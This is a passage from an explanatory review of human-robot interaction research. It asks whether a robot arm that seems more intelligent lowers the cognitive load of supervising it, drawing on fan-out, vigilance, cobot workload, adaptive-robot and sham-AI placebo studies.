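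If the worker doubts the arm and returns after two minutes instead of six, they spend half their time on it and can handle only two arms. A worker who trusts it too much and returns after 18 minutes spends only 10% of their time on it and could apparently handle ten. But each arm then runs below the acceptable level for 12 of those 18 minutes, and may take longer than two minutes to correct.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found this difference between what a robot can do and how people use it. They first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people often didn't trust the robots to solve small problems and gave them shorter goals. People also sensibly redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end,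 so early intervention isn't always a sign of distrust.

How long a robot can be left alone also depends on its real abilities. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students drive simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot that followed a series of waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction were at or near zero. In a smaller test with a real robot, taking instructions at each junction gave better peak performance than following waypoints, but performance fell faster when the robot was neglected. More autonomy therefore made the robot easier to leave alone, but not always better at the task.

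Greater intelligence can also make a robot harder to supervise. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself for long periods but takes its instructions in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take so long that a person spends more time on this robot than on a simpler one. At the pump bench, an arm that plans a new path each time may run longer without help, but when it stops, the worker first has to work out what it was trying to do.

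Fan-out is best understood as an upper limit. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it assumes an operator who switches between robots in an orderly way and ignores false alarms. Crandall and colleagues also considered only remote robots, which a person can neglect completely, whereas a pump assembler cannot completely neglect an arm moving past their wrist.

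### Which part of the job the robot takes over

A robot arm can also reduce the worker's load by taking over the checking. A widely used framework of types and levels of automation separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from not at all to completely, and then assess how each choice affects people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills.

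The pump arm acts almost entirely by itself but does none of the inspection. If the factory adds a camera that examines each seal, the machine gathers and analyses information that the worker used to gather. If the camera works well, the worker's load can fall without more crooked seals getting through. A face and a voice take over none of these functions, and they may mislead the worker into thinking that an arm that places seals so skilfully must also be inspecting them.

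A robot arm that detects its own errors still needs a worker to respond when it asks for help. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Kaber and colleagues divide this response into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding the situation and planning, and carrying out the plan. Self-inspection could replace many of the worker's routine checks, but a worker who hasn't looked at the arm for an hour may need longer to understand what went wrong.

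### The effort of watching for rare errors

So far, the effort of checking has depended only on how often the worker looks. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, suggests that staying ready to notice something is tiring in itself. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps.

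The need to stay ready may explain why people can rate monitoring, unlike simply waiting, as very demanding. Rich, Lowe and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions*, point out that semi-automated systems have created many situations in which people must keep paying attention but rarely respond, such as controlling train networks. A more reliable robot would put the pump assembler in the same position, since they would still have to watch just as carefully for errors even though there would be fewer to deal with.

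Low expectations might also make each glance less useful. In the dial experiment, people responded to 31% of threshold crossings on the slowest dial and at least 47% on each of the others. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, since each video lasted only 90 seconds.

Suppose the worker in the checking model checks once a minute, but each look catches an existing error only half the time. An error then goes unnoticed for an average of a minute and a half instead of half a minute, and the total cost doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The worker's best response would be to check about 1.7 times a minute, but somebody who is tired of watching a reliable robot is more likely to check less often.

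The main objection is that vigilance experiments are unlike most work beside a robot. Participants usually watch one thing with nothing else to do, while the pump assembler drives screws and looks up now and then. The theory also applies only to people who keep trying to detect errors. A worker convinced that the arm never fails may stop watching, which could reduce both their load and the number of errors they catch. Vigilance theory is therefore most relevant where the rules require workers to keep inspecting.

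### Too little to do

According to the underload hypothesis, people have less attention available when a task demands very little of them. If cognitive load is the share of available attention that a task takes up, it might not fall when a robot needs less supervision. Suppose supervising a robot arm takes 40 of a worker's 100 units of attention. A more reliable arm takes only 30, but the worker becomes less alert and has only 75 units available. The load is 40% in both cases.

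The best-known version is the theory of malleable attentional resources, which the psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton developed from experiments in a driving simulator. They gave drivers a visual side task and found that when more of the driving was automated, drivers got fewer answers right for each second they spent looking at the task. Young and Stanton took this to mean that the drivers' attentional capacity had shrunk along with the demands on it.

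But people with time to spare may simply work more slowly. Drivers who don't need to look back at the road can look at the side task for longer, which lowers the number of correct answers per second even if their capacity is unchanged. Researchers can't observe capacity directly, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. The hypothesis also seems less relevant to the pump assembler, whose own task keeps them busy, than to someone who only watches the arm.

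### Protecting oneself from the arm

A worker may also keep watching an arm they believe is perfectly competent, because it could hit them. In the terms of the SEEV model, the arm remains worth looking at because the worker wants to protect their hands, and it stands out because it moves. In the dial experiment, people looked more at fast-moving pointers even when the pointers were moving away from the threshold and so weren't a warning.

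Some evidence suggests that people stay alert beside robots. Lagomarsino and colleagues recorded higher skin conductance when people worked with a robot than with a human helper. This could reflect worry about being hit, but it could also reflect the novelty of working with a robot, and it doesn't show where people were looking.

If protective glances continue, a reduction in checking lowers total monitoring time by a smaller proportion. Suppose the assembler spends six seconds of every minute watching the arm's movements for safety and three seconds checking seals. If they come to believe that errors are four times rarer, they halve the time spent on seals, but total monitoring time falls only from 9 to 7.5 seconds.

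The objection to this theory is that workers get used to machines that have never hurt them, and may watch them less for that reason alone. This might happen faster with an arm that seems intelligent, if the worker assumes it can sense where their hands are. If the cobot stops only on contact, the worker may not discover the mistake until the arm hits their hand.

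## Experiments that change what the robot does

Changing the robot and measuring the worker's load is the most direct way to test whether a better robot is less tiring to work beside. Researchers have varied how much of the task the robot does, who sets the pace, how the arm moves and whether it announces its next move. Most measured load with the NASA-TLX, and few recorded how often people checked the robot.

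### Working with a cobot or without one

Working with a cobot doesn't reliably raise or lower cognitive load. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies published between 2009 and 2024. In one study, people reported less mental and physical load at a workstation with a cobot than at a manual one, but in another, people reported about the same load with and without a cobot. In a third, load was no higher with a cobot than with a human partner.

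Results for particular robot features were more consistent. People tended to report more load when the cobot was fast, and less when they could set its speed themselves or when its actions were easier to follow. Harder tasks also raised load, as they would without a robot.

Bassi and colleagues could identify only 61 of the 1,031 participants as workers. Another 436 were students or researchers, and the studies didn't specify the occupations of the rest. All but two of the studies took place in laboratories. A student using a cobot for the first time has to work out what it does, and that effort may disappear after a week on the job.

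*The Impacts of Human-Cobot Collaboration on Perceived Cognitive Load and Usability* found similar load with and without a cobot. Working alone, 32 people copied three models in Duplo bricks, and 22 others did so with a cobot that placed bricks at the same time. The average weighted NASA-TLX score was 37.5 for people working alone and 35.5 for those with the cobot. Given the spread of the scores, the cobot could have lowered load by as much as ten points or raised it by about six.

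Other measures changed much more. People with the cobot made two errors on average instead of eight, and 51 hand and arm movements instead of 74. But each model took them 136 seconds instead of 55, partly because they had to wait about ten seconds each time the cobot stopped to photograph the bricks. They still felt less time pressure.

The cobot in this experiment also checked the person's work, pointing out mistakes on a screen and sometimes fetching a brick to correct them. This probably helps explain the lower error count. The cobot gave people something new to follow but relieved them of some handling and checking. These effects may have cancelled out, so the similar load scores don't show that supervising a robot is effortless. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because they took part in different months, as the cobot wasn't ready for the first group.

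### How much of the work the robot does

To separate these effects, researchers can keep the robot in place and change only its share of the work. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people steer a robot arm along a winding path for ten seconds at a time. The arm stood in the next room, and participants saw a computer rendering of it on a screen. The arm's commanded position was a weighted average:

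commanded position = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

The parameter γ set how much control the robot had, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each participant did one round at a low setting (0 or 0.2) and one at a high setting (0.6 or 0.8), without being told which was which.

The robot's command was always on the path, so giving the robot a larger share of control (γ) reduced the effect of the person's errors. If the person's hand was 5 cm off the path, the commanded position was 4 cm off at γ = 0.2 and 1 cm off at γ = 0.8.

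Participants noticed that the robot was more autonomous at the high settings. They also trusted it more and reported clearly less load on the NASA-TLX. But the two other measures of load were about the same at high and low settings, with no significant differences. One was how accurately participants tapped a rhythm from memory while steering, and the other was based on fluctuations in pupil size.

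One possible explanation is that people had more attention to spare but didn't use it for tapping. Some said that high autonomy made the steering "more manageable and interesting", so they may have used the spare attention for steering. Another is that the questionnaire partly measured success. The plain average of the NASA-TLX includes how well people think they did and how frustrated they were, and both can improve when the arm stays on the path, even if steering takes just as much thought.

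The trust results have a similar problem. People whose arm strayed further from the path tended to trust the robot less (a correlation of −0.56), and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been more comfortable with a robot that performed better. The experiment didn't include a robot with a large share of control but poor aim, which would have helped to separate the effect of autonomy from that of accuracy.

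The participants were also steering continuously rather than supervising. For the pump assembler, the equivalent would be an arm that steadies the screwdriver in their hand. Such an arm might reduce the effort of driving a screw without making it easier to notice a crooked seal.

### Who leads, and how fast

Giving the robot more control can also raise load. van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, had 20 people fill boards with pink and brown tiles opposite a two-armed cobot. The person filled one row of six slots and the cobot the other, and tiles facing each other had to match in colour. Before placing each tile, participants also had to count small T shapes on its back. They filled ten boards in each of three conditions:

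- **Human lead.** Marks on the board showed the person which colour went where, and they chose the order. The robot then placed a matching tile opposite each of theirs.
- **Fast robot lead.** The robot chose the colour and the slot, and the person had to match it. The robot worked one tile ahead, so the person never had to wait.
- **Slow robot lead.** The robot also chose, but it didn't start its next tile until the person had placed theirs.

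The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and participants had 90 seconds for each board.

Reported mental, physical and temporal demand, effort and frustration were all lower when people led than when the robot led at the fast pace. People who led also worked slightly faster, taking 6.8 seconds per tile instead of 7.5. When the robot led at the slow pace, each tile took 8.5 seconds, and only mental and temporal demand were lower than at the fast pace. Some of these differences are fairly weak. With a stricter threshold to allow for five comparisons (p < 0.01), leading would have significantly reduced only mental and temporal demand, and the slower pace only temporal demand.

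People who led may have felt less load because they could largely ignore the robot. The board showed them which colours they needed, whereas people who followed had to watch which tile the robot placed and where. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that followers may have paid more attention to the robot because they had to follow it or because it was less predictable. If so, the experiment comes close to measuring how much load watching a robot adds, although participants watched for instructions, not errors.

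But people who led also had more control over their work, which can reduce strain by itself. To separate the effect of control from that of having to watch the robot, researchers could let the robot lead but have a light beside each slot show the person the colour. The person could then ignore the robot without controlling the order. The ratings also seem to have influenced one another, since people reported less physical demand when they led even though they handled the same number of tiles.

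These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, because more robot autonomy probably reduces load when it removes work and raises load when it only removes choices. When the robot took more control of the steering, it also removed most of the person's errors. When it took control of the tiles, the person still had six tiles to place and also had to keep up with the robot's decisions.

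### How the arm plans its movements

In the pump bench example, an arm that plans a new path each time might look smarter than one that repeats a taught motion. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2023) tested something very similar in *Evaluation of Perceived Intelligence for a Collaborative Manipulator*. They had 48 people do a task of their own while a cobot worked in the same space. The cobot's four motion planners differed in whether it followed a fixed path or continuously replanned its movement, and in whether it slowed down further in response to the person's heart rate. Each participant worked with all four planners, and every possible order was used across participants.

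Neither the choice of planner nor previous experience with robots made a significant difference to how intelligent the cobot seemed. This is evidence against the first link in the chain, at least for differences in motion, because it suggests that a robot can become more adaptable without seeming more intelligent to the person beside it.

The result may be partly due to the measure, because people rated the cobot on a single five-point scale from "non-intelligent" to "intelligent", which could miss small differences. They were also busy with their own task and may not have noticed how the arm chose its path, and the same could happen to a worker assembling pumps.

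Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, compared how safe people felt with the same types of planner, also with 48 people. Without the heart-rate feature, people felt safer when the cobot followed a fixed path, although the fixed path could make it less productive. A worker who feels less safe has more reason to watch the arm, so people might check the more adaptable cobot more often for their own safety, without thinking it more intelligent.

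Each planner ran for four minutes, and people rated the cobot significantly more intelligent after the second session than after the first, whichever planners they had seen. Ratings kept rising in the third and fourth sessions, but not significantly. Tusseyeva, Sandygulova and Rubagotti (2024), in *Perceived Intelligence in Human–Robot Interaction*, suggest that robots seem more intelligent as people work out the rules behind their behavior.

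Their review of 25 papers gives only weak support for this. Perceived intelligence didn't change significantly in nine of the studies that followed people over several sessions. It rose in three, but in one of those it also fell for people whose virtual agent made no gestures. Most of these experiments used humanoid or talking robots, and few lasted more than several weeks, so they are weak evidence of how intelligent a robot arm would seem after six months.

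An older experiment in the review shows that behavior can affect perceived intelligence when people see the robot succeed or fail. Participants guided a robot to a hidden object by calling out "hot" or "cold". The robot responded to their words in the first and third rounds but wandered at random in the second. Its ratings were lowest in the second round and highest in the third, even though it behaved the same way in the third as in the first. So people may judge a robot partly against what they saw last. If a factory replaces an unreliable arm, workers might think more highly of the new one than they would have without the comparison.

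The order of sessions can also affect measured load. If people always worked with the simple robot first and the adaptable one second, the second would tend to seem more intelligent and take less effort only because people had got used to the work. Researchers therefore need to vary the order, as Tusseyeva and colleagues did.

### Announcing the next move

A robot can also be easier to follow if it shows where it will move next. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports two identical studies of this, with 42 people each. Participants sat opposite a cobot as it reached toward one of six coloured squares, and had to select that square on a tablet as early as they could. Selecting it sooner left them more time for a memory task.

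In each study, the cobot's display showed 14 people a pair of simple eyes that turned toward the target one second before the arm moved. Another 14 saw arrows, and the rest saw a blank display. The researchers explained the cues beforehand. Each person watched 38 movements, and in two from the middle block, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square.

| Study and cue | First look at target (seconds) | Correct prediction (seconds) | NASA-TLX | Trust before false cues | Trust after false cues | Trust at the end |
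|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, eyes | 2.5 | 3.7 | 62.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 1, arrows | 2.9 | 4.1 | 59.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1, no cue | 3.3 | 4.4 | 55.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2, eyes | 2.5 | 3.6 | 56.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 2, arrows | 2.6 | 3.8 | 59.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 2, no cue | 3.0 | 4.1 | 66.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The times and NASA-TLX scores are averages over the whole experiment, and trust is on a five-point scale.

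While the cues were reliable, people shown eyes as a cue looked at the target and predicted it significantly sooner than people shown no cue. Arrows helped less consistently. Scores on the memory task didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though people shown eyes had more time for it.

People whose robot had eyes reported the most workload in the first study but the least in the second. Averaged over both studies, the scores are almost the same: 59.7 with eyes, 59.4 with arrows and 61.0 with no cue. The second study alone gave moderate statistical evidence that workload differed between the groups, but answers to a separate question about stress didn't support this. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch call the workload findings inconclusive. They had expected no clear difference, since a cue makes the robot easier to predict but also gives people one more thing to look at.

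The eye-tracking data fit that expectation. In the middle block of the first study, people with no cue looked at the arm about 31 times in six movements and at the display three times. People shown eyes looked at the arm 20 times and at the display 16 times. In the second study, the numbers were 25 and 4 without a cue, and 18 and 15 with eyes. The cue did not reduce the total number of looks at the robot in either study, but it led people to check the robot's announcements more often and its actions less often.

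This is a risk for a supervisor because the announcement can be wrong. After the two false cues, people took longer to predict the target, and the group shown eyes lost its advantage over the group with no cue. Their trust fell by more than a point. They also looked at the arm for longer at a time, presumably to confirm where it was going. During the last block, which had no false cues, predictions got faster again and trust rose until it was no longer significantly lower than before the errors. It was still about 0.4 points lower in the group shown eyes, though, and groups of 14 are too small to rule out a lasting effect.

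These people could adjust because most of them noticed the false cues (25 of 28 in the first study and 22 of 28 in the second). In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the researchers hadn't explained the cues. Ten of 28 people said they never used them, and only nine noticed the errors. People predicted no faster with the cues, and their load didn't differ. A robot's eyes, if unexplained, might have as little effect on a factory worker who also has screws to drive.

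The eyes also helped people without making the robot seem noticeably more capable of thought. Participants' ratings of its capacity for things like planning actions didn't differ significantly between the groups. The ratings were slightly higher with eyes than with no cue in the first study and slightly lower in the second. This capacity isn't quite the same as perceived intelligence, but it is close enough to suggest that the eyes helped because they carried useful information.

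Signals become more important when the worker can't see the robot. In *Enhancing the Supervision of Out-of-View Robots* (Kassem, Shahu and colleagues, 2023), 26 people in virtual reality solved mathematics problems while supervising a robot they couldn't see. In some conditions, they had a screen that showed the robot, feedback through several senses, or both. With this support, people did better at the robot task but worse at mathematics, and their reported cognitive load didn't change.

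The support seems to have moved attention from one task to the other. The researchers would have missed its effect if they had recorded only load, and the drawback for the other task if they had recorded only supervision. A signal that helps the pump assembler catch more crooked seals could similarly slow down the screwdriving, and people at the factory would notice that sooner than a change in a questionnaire score.

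### Robots that respond to the worker's load

Some researchers want the robot to estimate the worker's load and adjust its behavior when the load gets too high. Xiong and colleagues' camera system keeps the parts of its load score separate, partly so that the robot could respond to each one differently. The robot could move more slowly if a worker hesitates during handovers, or simplify the sequence if the worker's attention keeps jumping between areas. They leave the robot's response for a later step.

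*Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* describes a complete system that Aygun, Fu and colleagues built and tested in a simulated space station. Two people in virtual-reality headsets worked with two simulated robots to repair damaged power tubes. A person had to switch a tube off, a robot repaired it, and a person switched it on again. Meanwhile, the people had to mark rock formations on a map.

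The headsets measured pupil size, and software subtracted the effect of brightness, which it had learned for each person by showing them a screen that went from black to white. The software also used a practice round that became steadily harder to set each person's threshold for high load, at two standard deviations above their average signal. During the experiment, it checked every 30 seconds whether either person had exceeded their threshold.

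Normally, the robots patrolled the station and reported which wing contained a damaged tube. When load was high, a robot that found a damaged tube also gave the tube's number, waited beside it and reminded people to switch it off. While it waited, the robot couldn't look for other damaged tubes. The 13 pairs with usable data repaired 8.5 tubes on average with the adaptive robots and 4.5 with robots that never adapted. Fewer tubes broke permanently (9.2 instead of 12.2), but performance on the map task didn't improve significantly.

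Aygun and colleagues used pupil size to control the robots but didn't report whether cognitive load was lower with the adaptive ones. Better performance isn't enough to show that it was, because people who get a specific tube number and a reminder can repair more tubes while working just as hard.

It is also unclear how much the load measurement contributed. The robots spent about 80% of their time in the adaptive mode, so a robot that always gave the tube number might have done nearly as well without any sensor. The researchers argue that waiting beside tubes constantly would have hurt performance, but they didn't test this. They also excluded three pairs in which at least one person's load never exceeded the threshold in the adaptive condition, so the results mainly describe people for whom the system was active.

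Experiments with real robot arms have found lower load, but slower or smoother motion might explain it. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), 16 people worked with a robot that adjusted its speed while working and with one that always ran at full speed. With the adaptive robot, their pupils were about 15% smaller on average and they reported less load. But the adaptive robot averaged only 67% of the other robot's speed. Comparing it with a robot that always ran at that slower speed would have shown whether the adjustments mattered.

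*Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off* (2022) included a better comparison. Twelve people worked with an arm that moved as fast as possible, one that moved as smoothly as possible, and one that switched between faster and smoother motions according to their heart-rate variability. Load was highest with the fastest arm and about equally low with the other two, so adapting to the person reduced load no more than constant smoothness did. The adaptive arm's advantage was that it could speed up whenever the person seemed relaxed.

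Adaptation doesn't always help, however. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes experiments in which a robot adjusted its speed to people's stress and pace, which reduced stress while keeping production high. But when Tusseyeva and colleagues slowed their cobot according to heart rate, productivity fell and people felt no safer. At the pump bench, such a cobot might also slow down when lifting a housing raised the worker's heart rate, even if the worker wasn't struggling.

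More help from a robot can also make people worse supervisors. In a polishing experiment that the personalisation review describes, a high level of robot assistance helped people recover from fatigue but reduced their situation awareness. An adaptive robot that takes over more work whenever its supervisor is overloaded may therefore make the supervisor less aware of what it is doing at those times.

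### Why these experiments can't isolate perceived intelligence

When researchers improve a robot's behavior, they usually change both how intelligent it seems and how much work it leaves for the person. Suppose the pump factory installs an arm that makes half as many errors. Workers rate it as more intelligent, and their average NASA-TLX score falls from 57 to 50. The score could have fallen because workers had fewer crooked seals to fix, because they checked less when the arm seemed more intelligent, or both.

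Even if workers checked less often, that wouldn't show that the arm's perceived intelligence was the reason. In the simple checking model, a worker who knows that errors have halved, perhaps just from counting crooked seals, should check about 29% less often, whatever they think of the arm's intelligence.

Comparing people who worked with the same robot doesn't solve the problem either, because those who found the task easy might have given the robot credit for it.

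The motion planners and the predictive eyes are exceptions because they changed the robot's behavior without clearly changing how intelligent or capable of planning it seemed. Perceived intelligence would therefore have been an unlikely explanation for any drop in load. But the cue studies found no consistent change in load, and the planner study compared impressions of the robot, not the effort of working beside it.

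To isolate perceived intelligence, researchers have to keep the robot's movements, speed and errors the same and change only what people believe about it, for example through its description or appearance. They could also do the reverse and give two robot arms the same face and introduction but different error rates. If workers checked both arms equally often at first and then began to check the more error-prone one more often, they would be responding to the errors they found and not to the face.

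## Experiments that change only the robot's description or appearance

Researchers can isolate the effect of a worker's beliefs about a robot by borrowing the placebo design from medicine. Some patients in a drug trial take a pill with no active ingredient. If they feel better than patients who took nothing, the difference could come from their expectation that the pill would work, but not from its chemistry.

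At the pump bench, a researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of the workers that the robot arm uses the latest AI, and tell the others that it repeats a path somebody taught it. Everyone would work with the same arm. If the workers who heard about the AI looked at the fixture less often or reported less load, their beliefs about the arm would have to be the cause.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguish two uses of this design. A placebo study compares a sham system with no system to measure the effect of the belief alone, while a placebo-controlled study compares a sham system with a working one to measure what the technology adds. The experiments on robots that adapt to people's stress or workload could have included a sham by having some participants work with an ordinary robot that they thought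 was adapting to them. The researchers would then have known how much of the benefit came from that belief.

The design only works if people believe the description, so researchers have to ask them beforehand what they expect and afterwards whether they were suspicious. The description also mustn't contain useful information. A worker who hears that the arm always places the red seals last may find the arm easier to follow, however intelligent they think it is. Changes in appearance are harder to interpret than changes in description, because a face also gives the worker something new to look at.

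### Sham AI on screen tasks

The experiments closest to this design used computer tasks rather than robots. In Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, people unscrambled 20 words, with up to 45 seconds for each. The researchers told one group that the difficulty wouldn't adapt to them, another that it would depend on their errors, and a third that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through their webcam. Everyone actually got the same 20 words in random order. The researchers analyzed data from 255 of the 369 participants, after excluding people who failed checks such as whether they had understood the instructions. In a second experiment, 100 new people each solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and the researchers analyzed data from 75 of them.

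Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, used a faster task. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and people chose which of two letters it had been. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI switched on and 200 times with it off. The AI supposedly measured their stress through finger electrodes and adapted the pace. The researchers told about half of the 64 participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and told the others the opposite.

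von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and had them click on targets of different sizes and at different distances. In one round, the students knew it was an ordinary mouse. In another, they thought that AI was predicting and smoothing their cursor movements, and in another, that AI was adjusting the cursor using signals from a sensor under their other hand. The researchers even staged a small set-up error to make the connection to the AI look real.

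| Experiment | Expected performance | Actual performance | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Better with error-based adaptation than with none; no significant difference for the webcam AI | 70.6% correct with no adaptation, 71.1% with error-based, 67.6% with webcam AI | 65.4 with no adaptation, 64.3 with error-based, 65.9 with webcam AI |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 21.1 of 40 puzzles without AI, 24.4 with AI | 60.8% correct without AI, 61.2% with AI | 66.8 without AI, 71.8 with AI |
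| Kloft and colleagues | 130 of 200 letters without AI, 142 with AI | 89.4% correct without AI, 90.1% with AI | Estimated difference close to zero |
| von Felten and colleagues | 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary mouse, 5.6 with either AI | 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with predictive AI, 5.60 with the sensor | 39.2 with the ordinary mouse, 37.6 with predictive AI, 35.7 with the sensor |

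The expected scores for the letter task are averages of the estimates people gave before and after the task. Bits per second combine the speed and accuracy of clicking.

None of these experiments found a significant effect on workload, but some rule one out better than others. In the second puzzle experiment, people reported five points more load with the sham AI. The statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about half a point less to ten points more, so a large reduction is unlikely. People may have found it stressful to have a webcam supposedly reading their face. For the letter task, the interval was about four points either way on a scale from 6 to 120. The mouse experiment is the least conclusive. Average load was slightly lower with both kinds of sham AI, but a sample of 28 is too small to distinguish a real reduction of a few points from chance.

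The first puzzle experiment also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because the description of the webcam AI didn't clearly raise people's expectations. The description did raise them in the second experiment, where each person could compare the two versions. People expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, but solved about 24 both times. Afterwards, they still thought they had done better with the AI.

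Expectations of AI were also hard to lower. In the letter task, even people who had heard that the AI made earlier users worse expected to do better with it. Kloft and colleagues repeated this part online with 90 people who all read the negative description. Those who had to pass a test on what they had read no longer predicted more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to do better overall. If factory workers react the same way, a supervisor's warning that the arm's new AI is unreliable may not stop them from expecting too much of it.

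In the letter task, people were also slightly faster with the sham AI (604 milliseconds instead of 611) and slightly more accurate. Using a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to choose, Kloft and colleagues estimated that people gathered evidence faster with the sham AI and waited for slightly more of it before choosing. They may have been concentrating harder, although neither the NASA-TLX nor their skin conductance showed it. The difference in performance is tiny, and only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

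By contrast, nobody in the mouse experiment suspected that the AI was fake, even when interviewers asked about deception. Many participants said that the mouse that supposedly had predictive AI was smoother or faster, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. From the interviews alone, a researcher might have concluded that the AI made the task less tiring, but the questionnaire showed no significant difference.

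### Why these results don't settle the question for robots

The screen experiments couldn't test whether people who believe in a machine check it less. The AI supposedly chose puzzles, adjusted the pace or steadied the cursor, but people did the whole task themselves in every condition, so they had nothing to check and couldn't save attention by checking less. The lack of an effect on workload is therefore compatible with the claim that a robot's perceived intelligence reduces the cognitive load of supervising it.

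These experiments do test whether belief can reduce reported load without changing how people work. People might feel less burdened because they think they have help, or might give the answers they think the researchers want. Both effects seem small, at least in sessions of up to about an hour. So if workers at the pump bench reported much less load after hearing that the arm was intelligent, it would be more likely that they had changed how they worked, and not just how they filled in the questionnaire.

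The sham AI could in principle have lowered the total NASA-TLX score through the performance scale alone, since people overestimated their own performance in the second puzzle experiment. But von Felten and colleagues analysed the performance rating separately and found no significant difference, and Kosch and colleagues found none on any of the six scales in their second experiment.

### Describing a robot as more or less capable

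In experiments with robots, people work with or watch a machine that can fail, but researchers usually record what participants think of the robot rather than how tiring the work is or how often they check on it.

In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues had 35 people hang up a banner with an autonomous mobile robot that made errors. Beforehand, each person received a description of the robot that suggested either high or low functionality. After working with the robot, people with low expectations rated it as more reliable and trusted it more, while those with high expectations rated it as less reliable and their trust didn't change. After the first error, trust recovered more in the group with low expectations.

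Both groups may have been correcting their first impressions. Somebody who expects a clumsy robot and meets a mediocre one will raise their rating, while somebody who expects an excellent robot will lower theirs. If so, the description matters most before people have their own evidence. Workers might then lose confidence in a new robot arm within a few days if their factory exaggerates what it can do.

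But workers can only correct an impression if they notice the errors, and a mistake in hanging a banner is probably easier to notice than a crooked seal. The experiment also concerned perceived reliability and trust, not load or monitoring. It doesn't show whether people with high expectations watched the robot less before its first error, when the description would most likely have made a difference.

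The effect of what people hear about a robot also seems to depend on which robot it is. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed online participants a video of a robot in a restaurant that either worked perfectly or kept failing. Participants then watched the same robot fail in a museum. In half of the museum videos, the robot explained each failure, for example by apologising that an object had been too heavy to carry. Some participants saw Furhat, a stationary robot with an animated face, and others saw Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels with a static face.

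The researchers had first checked that the restaurant videos changed expectations in a test with 200 other people. Those who saw the perfect version gave both robots clearly higher ratings for seeing, hearing and understanding. In the main experiment, with 415 people, explanations improved impressions of Furhat, especially among people with low expectations, but made little difference for Pepper.

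The type of robot may not be the only reason for this difference. Pepper dropped an object, while Furhat's failures were all in communication, and an apology may do less to excuse a dropped object. Participants only watched videos and had no task of their own, so the study measured neither load nor monitoring. For the pump bench, its most useful result may be that two minutes of watching a robot succeed or fail elsewhere can set people's expectations, so a worker who has seen a polished promotional video of the arm doesn't start with a neutral opinion.

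### Whether an explanation changes how people supervise

Only one of these robot experiments measured monitoring. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people played the computer game Snake while a small robot drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as water or a comet. They couldn't pause the game, so they risked steering the snake into a wall whenever they looked at the robot.

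Each person supervised three runs of about a minute. The robot entered one of the wrong squares early in one run and late in another, and made no errors in the third. The researchers told half of the participants only which squares to report. They told the others that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares, and to press the button if it entered one anyway. A different strip of coloured tape on each run made the same robot look like three robots.

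Rosenthal and Carter measured neglect tolerance, or how long people can leave a robot unattended, by using performance in the game to estimate how much attention people gave the robot. They counted key presses and lost games in the ten seconds before and after each moment when the robot could make an error.

Across all three runs, the explanation had no significant effect on the game, but its effect differed between runs. In the first two, people who had heard the explanation tended to press more keys and lose fewer games. In the third, the groups were about the same. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the explanation helped people ignore an unfamiliar robot until they got used to it.

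This is the most direct evidence that a short description can change how people divide their attention between a robot and their own task, but it is weak. The difference between runs was only just significant for key presses (p = 0.045), though clearer for lost games (p = 0.014). The comparisons within individual runs weren't significant, and the time between key presses showed no such pattern. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the explanation may have stopped helping because people had become familiar with the robot, or because the third map was different.

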